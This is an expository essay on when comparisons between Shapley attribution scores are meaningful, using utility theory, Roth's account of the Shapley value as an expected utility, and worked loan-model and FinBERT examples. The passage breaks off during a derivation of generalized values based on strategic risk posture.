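# Which comparisons between Shapley attribution scores are meaningful

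## Shapley scores, utilities and the question of what can be compared

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among those who took part in it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of people can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. Economists use it to divide costs and profits, and political scientists use it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. In machine learning, a model may take in dozens of facts about a person, or hundreds of words of text, and return a single number. The Shapley value splits that number among the facts or words, giving each an attribution score that measures how much it contributed to the output. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, trace the method's use in machine learning to work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in 2014 and by Lundberg and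 Lee in 2017.

Shapley values have since become the de facto standard for scoring input features, according to Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), who studied how people use them in areas such as credit assessment and fraud detection in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Analysts in the study saw a model's risk score, a bar chart of the Shapley scores behind it and a few plain-language reasons that the software derived from those scores. People read a bar chart by comparing the bars. They take the longest bar as the main reason, a bar twice as long as another as a reason twice as strong, and anything outside the top few as a detail. Over 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, no version of the scores made decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made reviewers more confident. Chen and Guo, who score the words of financial texts, want to go further and compare words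 within one statement and even across different statements.

Whether such comparisons are sound depends on what the scores measure. Two metres is twice as long as one metre, but 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Shapley meant his number to measure what having to play a game is worth to a player. That makes it a kind of utility, which in economics is a number that represents someone's preferences, and economists have precise rules about which comparisons of utilities make sense. The economist Alvin Roth later asked which comparisons of Shapley values those rules allow.

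### How a prediction becomes a game

Here, a game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a number to every subset of them. A subset S is called a coalition, and its number, v(S), is called its worth. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains the worth as the total surplus, in money or power, that S initially has available. One of Serrano's examples is a parliament of 100 seats in which a bill needs 51 votes. Two large parties hold 48 seats each, and four small parties hold one seat each. A coalition has worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot. The Shapley value is 0.3 for each large party and 0.1 for each small party. The small party's value is ten times its share of the seats because the large parties have to compete for the small parties' votes.

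To explain a single prediction, the analyst treats the input's features as the players and defines v(S) as the model's output when only the features in S are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this step as often the most consequential choice in the method. The model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst must fill in values for those outside S. The simplest way is to copy them from a reference input, a fixed input that represents the absence of information. Other ways of filling them in produce different games.

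Chen and Guo use a reference input to explain sentiment scores from FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text. They convert its output into a score between −1 and 1. A sentence about a company with strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94, and their reference, the bland "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores about −0.04. The players are the phrases "strong", "earnings" and "for this quarter", and the worth of a coalition is the score FinBERT gives to the reference sentence with that coalition's phrases put in. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores.

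### The formula and its four axioms

A player's marginal contribution is the change in worth when that player joins a coalition. It usually depends on who is there already: a tiny party in Serrano's parliament adds nothing to a coalition of one large and one tiny party, which has 49 votes, and everything to a coalition of one large and two tiny parties, which has 50. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. It is the player's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the players could join, starting from nobody. For a set N of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

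$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is also the number of ways to order n players. The members of S can come before player i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) equivalently describes the Shapley value as the player's expected contribution when the players enter in random order.

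Shapley wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a rule for valuing games should satisfy, and proved that this average is the only rule that satisfies them all. His paper had three axioms, but later authors usually list four.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the worth of all players together minus the worth of none.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same score.
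- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if the worths in one game are a weighted sum of the worths in other games, its scores are the same weighted sum of the scores in those games.

Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty coalition to zero, so the scores add up to v(N). A model returns some number even when every feature is absent, which is why the efficiency axiom in attribution subtracts that number from v(N). *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) follows a common convention and treats the number as an intercept that, added to the scores, gives the model's output.

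Linearity has the weakest claim to fairness of the four. Serrano regards its core, additivity (the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores), as a mathematical convenience. He cites Peyton Young's 1985 proof, which derives the same formula without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Hart (1990), in a footnote in *Advances in Value Theory*, interprets additivity in terms of a gamble. If chance will decide, with equal probability, which of two games the players are to play, a player's value before the draw is the average of that player's values in the two games. Under this interpretation, the axiom expresses a view about what a gamble between games is worth. Utility theorists also use gambles to put numbers on preferences.

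### A loan model with three features

A bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its model returns the log-odds of repayment: the logarithm of the probability that the applicant repays divided by the probability that the applicant does not. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean that repayment is likelier than default. The model has three features and computes

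log-odds = A + 2C + 2.5·B·C,

where A, B and C are each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. One can picture A as a steady job, B as a long credit history and C as a clean repayment record. The job adds 1 to the log-odds whatever else is true. A clean record adds 2 by itself. A long history adds nothing by itself, but it adds 2.5 for an applicant whose record is clean.

The applicant in question has all three features, and the reference input has none. With three players there are eight coalitions.

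| Coalition | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| B, C | 2 + 2.5 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C | 1 + 2 + 2.5 | 5.5 |

Three players can join in six orders. For example, in the order A, B, C, the worth goes from 0 to 1 when A joins, stays at 1 when B joins and rises to 5.5 when C joins.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
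|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

The scores are therefore A = 1, B = 1.25 and C = 3.25. They add up to 5.5, the worth of all three features minus the worth of none. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. B can join the empty coalition, A, C, or A with C, and the weights of these coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. B adds 0, 0, 2.5 and 2.5 to their worth, so its score is 2.5 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 1.25.

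The same scores also follow from the axioms, and this derivation shows why no other rule satisfies them. The model's formula is a sum of three pieces, each of which is a game. In the first, every coalition containing A is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. B and C are null players and score 0, so by efficiency A scores 1. In the second, every coalition containing C is worth 2 and the rest are worth 0, so C scores 2 for the same reason. In the third, every coalition containing both B and C is worth 2.5 and the rest are worth 0. A is a null player and B and C are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency B and C score 1.25 each. By linearity, the scores for the whole model are the sums over the three games: 1 for A, 1.25 for B, and 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 for C. The 2.5 is the interaction of B and C, the part of their joint worth that smaller subsets don't account for. Every game, with any number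 of players, is a sum of such interactions, so the axioms determine the score of every player in every game.

Someone who looks at the bars for this applicant could conclude that C matters more than B and B more than A, that C matters 2.6 times as much as B (3.25 / 1.25), and that C's lead over B is eight times B's lead over A (2 / 0.25). The arithmetic is correct, but the claims may describe nothing beyond how somebody chose to write the numbers down. The same doubt arises for any scale of measurement, and utility theorists carefully worked out which comparisons of utilities are meaningful.

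### What a utility function represents

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of satisfaction. In the 1930s and 1940s, as *Expected utility* (2002) recounts, they rebuilt economic analysis on preferences, meaning which of two things a person would choose, and seemed to have eliminated the older notion. Almost immediately, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced a measurable utility, based on choices under risk. A lottery is any prospect that yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities. An expected utility function gives each outcome a number and each lottery the probability-weighted mean of its outcomes' numbers. The numbers are chosen so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher mean.

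Not everyone has preferences that fit such a function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010) states it, applies to anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two lotteries. If they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. If y ranks between x and z, some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y. And if they prefer x to y, mixing both with the same chance of a third lottery does not change the preference.

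Suppose Ann prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We assign the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between the bicycle for certain and a lottery that yields the car with probability p and otherwise nothing, and vary p until she is indifferent. If this happens at p = 0.6, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6, because that is the lottery's expected utility.

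The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If another observer assigns 20 to getting nothing and 30 to the car, the same indifference gives the bicycle 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Both observers describe Ann equally well. In general, if u is an expected utility function for her, then so is w = a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. The mean of w over a lottery is a times the mean of u, plus b, so w puts all lotteries in the same order as u. Changing u to w in this way is called a positive affine transformation.

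Every expected utility function w for Ann is a positive constant times u plus another constant. If she values an outcome x as much as a chance u(x) of the car and nothing otherwise, then w(x) must equal the mean of w over that lottery, which is w(nothing) + u(x) × (w(car) − w(nothing)). A transformation that only keeps the outcomes in order can imply different choices. For example, squaring the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1 gives 0, 0.36 and 1. A coin toss between the car and nothing has a mean of 0.5 on both scales, so Ann would turn it down in favor of the bicycle if the bicycle's utility is 0.6 but accept it if the utility is 0.36.

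Ann's preferences therefore determine an equivalence class, the family of all functions that represent them equally well.

### A test for meaningful comparisons

Temperature has the same structure. Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which is a positive affine transformation, and neither scale represents warmth better. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) states the rule that textbooks across the sciences teach for such cases: one may infer from measurements only those claims that stay true under every admissible transformation, meaning every rewriting of the numbers that carries the same information. For an equivalence class, a comparison is therefore meaningful if its truth value is the same for every member. A meaningful comparison can still be false. For example, "ten degrees is warmer than twenty" is false whether both temperatures are in Celsius or both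 are in Fahrenheit, so it is meaningful.

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 25 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 77 degrees Fahrenheit. The order is the same on both scales, but the ratios are different. In Celsius, 20 is twice 10, while in Fahrenheit, 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twenty degrees is twice as warm as ten" describes the scale rather than the weather. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The rise from 10 to 20 is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9, again a ratio of two. This is because converting between the scales turns x into a·x + b. Subtracting a·y + b from a·x + b removes b and leaves a·(x − y), and dividing one such difference by another removes a. The ratio of a·x + b to a·y + b still depends on b, which can be any number.

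When a scale has a natural zero, we can't choose the zero point arbitrarily, so ratios are meaningful. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 per cent warmer than 10 degrees Celsius.

The verdicts for Ann's utilities match those for Celsius.

| Claim about Ann | With 0, 0.6 and 1 | With 20, 26 and 30 | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ranks the car above the bicycle | 1 > 0.6 | 30 > 26 | Yes |
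| The step from nothing to the bicycle is 1.5 times the step from the bicycle to the car | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | Yes |
| The car is worth 1.67 times as much to her as the bicycle | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 | 30 / 26 = 1.15 | No |

The ratio of steps is meaningful because it matches the odds of winning the car at which Ann accepts the lottery in place of the bicycle, 6 to 4. Nothing she does corresponds to the figure 1.67. The size of a single step isn't meaningful either, since the step from the bicycle to the car is 0.4 on one set of numbers and 4 on the other. Only the direction of the step is meaningful.

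Comparisons between two people are even harder to justify. Suppose that Ben, measured in the same way as Ann, has a utility of 0.3 for the bicycle. This doesn't show that the bicycle means more to Ann, because Ben's numbers can be rescaled separately from hers. If we multiply all of his by ten, his utility for the bicycle is 3 and hers is still 0.6, although neither of them would choose differently in any situation. *Shapley Values II* (2020) meets this problem in a calculation about charity. The players are GiveWell, which recommends charities, and a donor whose giving it influences, and the worths are in arbitrary units called "utilons". The essay tries separate tables in GiveWell's units and in the donor's, and warns that it might not even be meaningful to claim that the two value their respective units equally.

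Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, held that a value for bargaining games needs measurable utilities, not just a ranking of preferences. In his view, people who bargain have to settle how badly each of them wants a thing, and their utility differences become comparable in the process. The comparison then depends on facts about the negotiation as well as each person's choices among lotteries.

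*On Measurement Scales* is among the critiques of the rule about admissible transformations. It objects to the jump the rule makes from ordinal scales, which record only order, to interval scales such as Celsius. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which is ordinal, a group of minerals at levels 2, 3 and 4 has the same average as a group of three minerals at level 3. Replacing every level x with 2 to the power x keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8, so the textbook rule forbids comparing average hardness. Yet a researcher who knows that no step on the scale is three or more times as large as any other can exclude many of these transformations, and the rule may then forbid sound inferences. The objection is to the choice of the class of transformations, not to the logic of the test. A class that is too large for what people know makes the test reject sound comparisons,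 and one that is too small lets meaningless comparisons pass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem settles the class for Ann's utilities, but the class for Shapley scores is in dispute.

### Shapley's prospects and Roth's question

Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) begins with game theory's assumption that players "can evaluate, in their utility scales, every 'prospect'" that might result from a play of the game. Shapley wrote that anyone applying the theory would normally expect these prospects to include "the prospect of having to play a game", and that as long as the theory could not assign values to games, it could deal only with fairly simple situations in which games do not depend on other games. For example, a firm deciding whether to enter a negotiation has to know what taking part is worth to it before anyone has made an offer. Later game theorists have kept to this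 understanding. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) calls the value "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", and his 1990 survey likens it to the utility of a lottery.

Shapley also stated the assumptions he took from von Neumann and Morgenstern, including that utility is "objective and transferable". Serrano explains that transferability means there is something like money that moves payoff from any player to any other at a rate of one to one. When this holds, comparing players' payoffs means comparing sums of money, and Ann's and Ben's private scales do not matter. The features of a loan application have no preferences and no currency for transferring payoff between them.

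In *The expected utility of playing a game*, Roth (1988) describes meeting this difficulty while teaching his first graduate course in game theory. He had explained how utility functions represent preferences and which comparisons of utilities are meaningful. But when he turned to the Shapley value, he was "at a loss to explain precisely what comparisons could meaningfully be made" with it, if it was to be a utility in the sense of Shapley's opening paragraph.

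Roth named two properties of utility functions that make it hard to see the Shapley value as one. First, a utility function represents particular preferences, and people who agree about all certain outcomes may still disagree about lotteries and so have different expected utility functions. The Shapley formula refers to no person or attitude to risk, so it is unclear whose utility it could be. Second, every utility function involves some arbitrary choices, and only the features shared by all equivalent functions carry information, whereas the Shapley formula gives each player a single number. *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (Roth, 1977) had already given part of the answer by proving that the value is an expected utility function for preferences that are neutral to two kinds of risk.

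The loan applicant's scores for A, B and C are 1, 1.25 and 3.25, and which comparisons between them are meaningful depends on their scale. If the scores are like degrees Celsius, C's lead over B is eight times B's lead over A, but saying that C matters 2.6 times as much as B is as meaningless as calling 20°C twice as warm as 10°C. If the scale has a natural zero, as kelvin does, the ratio of 2.6 is meaningful too. If the scores are the payoffs of three separate players, each with a private scale like Ann's and Ben's, even the statement that B scores higher than A is meaningless.

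## How the Shapley value becomes a utility function

Ranking the players of a game by value seems to require comparing different people's utilities, which choices alone don't let us do. In 1977, Roth avoided that comparison by considering only one person's preferences. Suppose Ann is outside the games and can choose a role in one of them. She can prefer one role to another just as she can prefer a car to a bicycle. She might rather be a large party in Serrano's parliament than a small one, and rather be a small party there than one of twenty partners who must all agree before they can share one unit of profit. If her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, an expected utility function represents them, and Roth worked out when that function is the Shapley value.

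### Positions and the person who ranks them

Ann ranks positions. A position is a pair (v, i), where v is a game and i is a role in it. She can compare roles in different games. For example, van den Brink and Rusinowska (2017), who use Roth's method to rank places in networks in *The Degree Measure as Utility Function over Positions in Networks*, ask whether a person would rather head a small organization or be a middle manager in a large one. Ann also ranks lotteries over positions, such as a 30 per cent chance of C's role in the loan game and otherwise A's role in some other game.

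The players need no preferences of their own, because an outside decision maker can rank the roles. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018), for example, discusses police who choose which members of a terrorist network to neutralize or feed false information. The police rank the roles in the network without regard to the members' wishes. An evaluator can likewise rank roles in the loan game, even though a credit history has no preferences. To follow Roth's argument, we can treat each unit of log-odds as a thousand dollars that the players could share, and set aside for now what it would mean to occupy the role of a credit history.

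### Four conditions on Ann's preferences

Ann cares about roles and ignores names. If B and C swap labels throughout a game, she finds each role exactly as good as before. She is therefore indifferent between the positions of two players who contribute the same to every coalition, and owning something alone is equally good whichever player she is. A's position in a game where every coalition containing A is worth 1, and all others 0, is as good as C's position in the same game with C in place of A. We can call either position sole ownership of one unit.

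The person comparing positions is indifferent between being a null player in any game and having a role in the null game, where every coalition is worth 0. Van den Brink and Rusinowska note that Roth also required her to strictly prefer sole ownership of one unit to a role in the null game. Without this strict preference, the scale would have no second fixed point.

Two further conditions concern risk. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the players play the loan game or the null game. Averaging the two games coalition by coalition gives a third game with half the loan game's worths: 0.5 for A alone, 2.25 for B and C together and 2.75 for all three. If Ann is neutral to ordinary risk, she is indifferent between having C's position in this averaged game for sure and having C's position in whichever game the coin selects. In general, for any games v and w and any probability p,

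$$(pv+(1-p)w,\ i)\ \sim\ [\,p\,(v,i);\ (1-p)\,(w,i)\,],$$

where ~ means indifference and the brackets contain a lottery. Expected utility theory does not imply this condition, as Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, points out, because it does not specify how good the averaged game is. Plenty of people violate the condition. Anyone who would rather have a thousand dollars for sure than toss a coin for two thousand or nothing is averse to ordinary risk.

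Strategic risk comes from not knowing how much one will get out of the other players in a game. The unanimity game isolates this risk. It has a set S of r members, and a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of them and 0 otherwise. No member can earn anything without the others, so each can hold out for more, and the worths do not determine how they split the payoff. Flores and colleagues restate Roth's condition in terms of a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that Ann considers as good as the position. She is neutral to strategic risk if her certainty equivalent for a member's position is 1/r, which is 1/2 with two members and 1/4 with four. It would be lower if she dreaded bargaining and higher if she were confident of bargaining well.

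Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, illustrates this kind of risk with Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model. Two impatient players take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's offer, and chance decides who proposes first. The first proposer gets more than half. Before the draw, each player's expected share is exactly half, although neither will receive that amount. Because Ann is neutral, she values the prospect at half the pie and ignores the spread around it.

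### From the conditions to the formula

U(v, i) is Ann's utility for position i in game v. As with any expected utility function, its zero and scale can be chosen arbitrarily. Roth assigned 0 to a null position and 1 to sole ownership of one unit. Because Ann ignores names, these values apply to every role. The four conditions determine the rest of U.

Multiplying every coalition's worth in a game v by a constant c greater than 1 gives the game cv. The original game is then the average of cv, with weight 1/c, and the null game, with weight 1 − 1/c. By neutrality to ordinary risk, Ann is indifferent between position i in v for sure and a lottery that gives her position i in cv with probability 1/c and a null position otherwise. Since the null position has utility 0, U(v, i) = U(cv, i)/c, so multiplying a game by c multiplies the utility of every position in it by c. The same holds for constants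 between 0 and 1, because cv is then itself an average of v and the null game. In particular, sole ownership of c units has utility c, so the utilities of positions are on the same scale as the worths of coalitions. Flores and colleagues quote Roth's description of the new utility function as "compatible with the existing utility function that defines the game".

Next come sums. The game v + w is twice the average of v and w, so

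$$U(v+w,i)=2\,U\!\left(\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12 w,\ i\right)=2\left(\tfrac12 U(v,i)+\tfrac12 U(w,i)\right)=U(v,i)+U(w,i).$$

The argument also covers games with negative worths. The average of v and −v is the null game, so U(−v, i) must be −U(v, i). Shapley's additivity axiom, which Serrano regards as a mathematical convenience, therefore follows from Ann's attitude to lotteries between games.

Any game can now be split into unanimity games. Write u_S for the unanimity game with members S, and Δ(S) for the interaction of S. For a single player, Δ is simply the player's worth alone. For a pair, it is the pair's worth minus the two single interactions, and so on upwards, subtracting everything found so far inside the coalition. In the loan game, subtracting C's 2 from the 4.5 that B and C are worth together leaves their interaction of 2.5, and the same procedure leaves nothing for the other pairs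 or for all three players. The loan game is therefore

$$v = 1\cdot u_{\{A\}}+2\cdot u_{\{C\}}+2.5\cdot u_{\{B,C\}}.$$

The procedure always works because it sets Δ at each coalition to the amount that makes the sum correct there, and later steps affect only larger coalitions.

By neutrality to strategic risk, a member's position in a unanimity game with r members is as good as sole ownership of 1/r, which has utility 1/r. Non-members are null and get 0. Adding up the pieces gives

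$$U(v,i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|},$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions that include i. Each interaction is shared equally among the players who take part in it. For the loan game, this gives 1 for A, 1.25 for B and 3.25 for C, which are its Shapley values.

As players join a unanimity game in random order, the worth jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the r members arrives. Each member arrives last in 1/r of the orders, so the average marginal contribution is 1/r for a member and 0 for everyone else. The averaging rule and Ann's utility therefore agree on unanimity games, and both add up across sums of games, so they agree on every game. Conversely, anyone whose utility for positions is the Shapley value must be neutral to both kinds of risk, because the value of an averaged game is the average of the values and the value of a unanimity position is 1/r.

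Shapley assumed efficiency, but Roth's conditions do not include it. It comes instead from the certainty equivalents, because r positions valued at 1/r each add up to 1, the amount the members have to share. Ertemel shows that, given the conditions on null positions and ordinary risk, the values add up to 1 in every unanimity game if and only if efficiency holds in all games. Whether the scores add up to the total therefore depends partly on the evaluator's attitude toward bargaining.

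Ertemel also interprets the formula in terms of probabilities. Ann values a position as if a draw awarded the full value of each interaction to one of its members, chosen with equal probability. To her, C's position is as good as owning 2 outright plus a 50% chance of another 2.5, and B's is as good as a 50% chance of 2.5. The draw describes her indifferences and is not a proposed way for the players to settle their shares.

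An older reading also treats the value as an expected payoff, but it assumes a particular way of playing the game. In Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, the players arrive in random order, each receives the worth they add on arrival, and the Shapley value is a risk-neutral player's expected utility before the order is known. Kaneko and Wooders observe that the players are then playing a different game from the one the coalition worths were meant to describe. Roth's derivation needs only Ann's preferences and makes no assumption about arrivals.

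### What each comparison means as a choice

C's score of 3.25 exceeds B's score of 1.25 in the same game, which means that Ann would choose C's role over B's. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this order.

Ann can compare roles in different games in the same way, because her one utility function covers them all. Suppose a second applicant has a steady job and a clean record but no long credit history. In that applicant's game the interaction of B and C disappears, so the scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. Ann prefers C's role in the first game, worth 3.25, to C's role in the second, worth 2. She could also rank C's role in the second game above B's role in the first. Van den Brink and Rusinowska stress this advantage over methods that only rank positions within one network, since a person may well want to know whether a central position in a small network is better than a marginal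 one in a large network.

Comparing differences between scores requires a lottery. In the first game, C's lead over B is 2 and B's lead over A is 0.25. Suppose Ann can choose between B's role for sure and a lottery between C's role and A's role. She is indifferent when the chance of C's role is 1/9, because 1/9 × 3.25 + 8/9 × 1 = 1.25. The odds against getting C's role are then 8 to 1, which is also the ratio of the two leads. So "C's lead over B is eight times B's lead over A" describes which gambles Ann accepts, just as the ratio of steps between nothing, the bicycle and the car does.

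C's score is 3.25 times A's, a ratio that would be meaningless on an ordinary utility scale. Here we can interpret it using the step that multiplied games by a constant. Ann is indifferent between A's position for sure and a lottery that gives her C's position with probability 1/3.25, or about 0.31, and a null position otherwise. With the normalized numbers, the lottery's expected utility is (1/3.25) × 3.25 + (1 − 1/3.25) × 0 = 1, the same as the utility of A's position.

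If we double every number in Ann's utility and add 3, A becomes 5, C becomes 9.5 and the null position becomes 3. The lottery's expected utility is 4/13 × 9.5 + 9/13 × 3 = 5, so she is still indifferent, but the ratio of C's utility to A's has fallen from 3.25 to 9.5/5 = 1.9. In general, with utilities a·U + b, A's position and the lottery are both worth a + b, since 4/13 × (3.25a + b) + 9/13 × b = a + b. The statement about the lottery is invariant because it includes the null position. C's advantage over the null position is 3.25 times A's on every admissible scale, including this one, where (9.5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 3.25.

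Adding a reference point in this way would make almost any ratio meaningful. The claim that the car is worth 1.67 times as much to Ann as the bicycle failed the test because it mentioned only the car and the bicycle. Measured from getting nothing, the car's advantage is 1.67 times the bicycle's on both scales, since (30 − 20)/(26 − 20) = 10/6. Roth's conditions provide a fixed reference point, so nobody has to choose one for each comparison. All null positions in all games are equally good, and the Shapley formula always gives them 0. "C's position is worth 3.25 times A's" is therefore fair shorthand, provided that both speaker and listener understand it to mean "compared with a null position".

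The shorthand needs adjusting when a position is worse than null, as when its holder would have to pay. It is unhelpful to call a position with a value of 3 "minus three times as good" as one with a value of −1. But Ann is indifferent between a null position and a lottery that gives her the bad position with probability 3/4 and the good one with probability 1/4, and these odds of 3 to 1 equal the ratio of the sizes of the two values.

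Some ratios are meaningful under fewer assumptions. Van den Brink and Rusinowska treat a network as a game in which only pairs of linked nodes create worth, so a node's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links. They prove that if Ann is neutral to ordinary risk and her preferences satisfy some basic conditions like those above, her utility for a node must be a positive multiple of that total. They need no condition on strategic risk because every interaction involves exactly two players, so a different attitude to bargaining would change all the values by the same factor. If all links have weight 1, Ann is therefore indifferent between a node with three links and a coin toss between a node with six links and an isolated one, whatever her attitude to bargaining. By contrast, the ratio of 3.25 in the loan game depends on valuing half of the shared 2.5 at exactly 1.25, because A and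 C also have worth of their own.

### What transferable utility adds

All of this assumes that one number can describe what a coalition achieves. Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions behind this. The first, about the players' tastes, is that utility is transferable, meaning that a player's utility for an outcome x together with an extra amount of money m has the form u(x) + m. An extra dollar then adds the same utility however much money the player already has and whichever outcome occurs. When lotteries are involved, the players must also be indifferent between a coin toss over two sums of money and receiving their average for certain. The second assumption, about the rules, is that side payments are allowed, so players can give money to one another.

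Kaneko and Wooders illustrate the effect of side payments with three voters who choose between two policies by majority. The first policy is worth 10 to each of voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters cannot pay each other, the only possible payoffs are 10, 10 and 0 or 0, 0 and 15. If they can, voters 1 and 2 may adopt the first policy and each give voter 3 five, which leaves 5, 5 and 10, or the three may divide the 20 in any other way. The single number 20 describes what all three can achieve only if they can pay each other.

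In Roth's reading, transferable utility gives the unit of the scale a meaning outside the formula. A person must be able to hold 1/r of a unit, which is possible if the units are dollars. Transferable utility also makes the size of a single difference meaningful. C's lead over B is 2, so Ann would be indifferent between C's position and B's position with a sure extra 2 for B. The second alternative is formally B's position in the game v + 2u_{B}, which is worth 1.25 + 2 = 3.25. If the unit is a thousand dollars, she would pay up to two thousand dollars to trade B's role for C's. With Ann's car and bicycle, the size of a difference depended on the scale an observer chose for her utilities. Here it is a sum of money, which stays the same when her utility is rescaled.

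When utility is not transferable, the Shapley formula no longer has this status. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, derived utility functions for bargaining games without side payments. A risk-neutral evaluator's utility for these games is the Nash solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains. In 1967, Shapley instead used scaling factors for the players' separate utilities in place of a common currency. Under his definition, an outcome counts as the value of a game only if some set of these factors makes it both fair and efficient.

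### Comparisons that the theorem does not support

Roth's theorem doesn't support claims about how much two people value their roles. If Ann takes A's role and Ben takes C's, it doesn't follow that Ben gets 3.25 times as much out of the game as Ann does. The figure describes how a single neutral evaluator would choose between the two roles. If Ben is also neutral to both kinds of risk, he ranks all positions and lotteries as Ann does, and the Shapley value represents his preferences as well as hers. But, as with the bicycle, nothing fixes the size of his utility units relative to hers. Ertemel makes the same point about the condition that sole ownership of one unit is equally good in every role. That condition restricts one person's preferences and does not compare the utilities of different players.

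Transferable utility doesn't solve this problem. Kaneko and Wooders call it a common misunderstanding that games with side payments must involve comparisons between people. When Ann gives Ben a dollar, her utility falls by 1 and his rises by 1, because both scales count dollars. Only money has moved from one person to the other, though the matching changes make it look as if utility has. We can say from the scores that C's role is worth more dollars than A's, but not whether the dollars matter more to Ben than to Ann.

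The sum of two scores also need not equal what it would be worth to Ann to hold both roles at once. In a unanimity game with three members, each position is worth 1/3. Flores and colleagues observe that if two of the members act as one, only two parties remain, so the merged role is worth 1/2 rather than 2/3. In the loan game the sums happen to be right, because no interaction there involves more than two players. Efficiency guarantees only that all the scores together add up to the total.

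Positions with equal scores can also differ in risk. Kargin measures strategic risk by the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution over the random orders of joining, and gives an example in which three players all have a Shapley value of 20 but standard deviations of about 17.2, 15.2 and 12.4. A neutral evaluator is indifferent among the three roles. In the loan game, A always adds 1, so its standard deviation is 0. B adds either nothing or 2.5 and C adds either 2 or 4.5, each with equal chance, so both have a standard deviation of 1.25. Ann is indifferent between A's position and the lottery for C's only because she gives this spread no weight.

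## What neutrality to risk means when the players are features

To Ann, a role in a unanimity game with r members is as good as owning 1/r of a unit outright. Suppose Ben shares her other attitudes (he ignores names, finds all null positions equally good and is neutral to ordinary risk) but dislikes relying on partners, and is indifferent between a role in a two-member unanimity game and owning 0.3 of a unit outright. His preferences are as coherent as Ann's, so he too has an expected utility function for positions, but it gives the features of the loan application different scores from Ann's.

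### A family of utility functions

Write f(r) for the certainty equivalent of a member's position in a unanimity game with r members. For anyone who ignores names it depends only on r, and f(1) = 1 because a one-member unanimity game is sole ownership. Roth's derivation splits a game into unanimity games and adds up the pieces. It uses neutrality to strategic risk only in the last step, to value a member's position at 1/r. If we put f(r) there instead, the utility of a position is

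$$U(v,i)=\sum_{S\ni i} f(|S|)\,\Delta(S).$$

Each interaction that includes player i counts toward i's score at a rate that depends on how many players share it. Roth (1978) called the attitude that sets these rates the evaluator's strategic risk posture. Van den Brink and Rusinowska (2024), in *Degree centrality, von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility and externalities in networks*, also start from neutrality to ordinary risk and arrive at a class of values for games that includes the Shapley value.

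In the loan model, A scores 1, B scores 2.5·f(2) and C scores 2 + 2.5·f(2). The model has no three-member interactions, so these scores don't depend on f(3).

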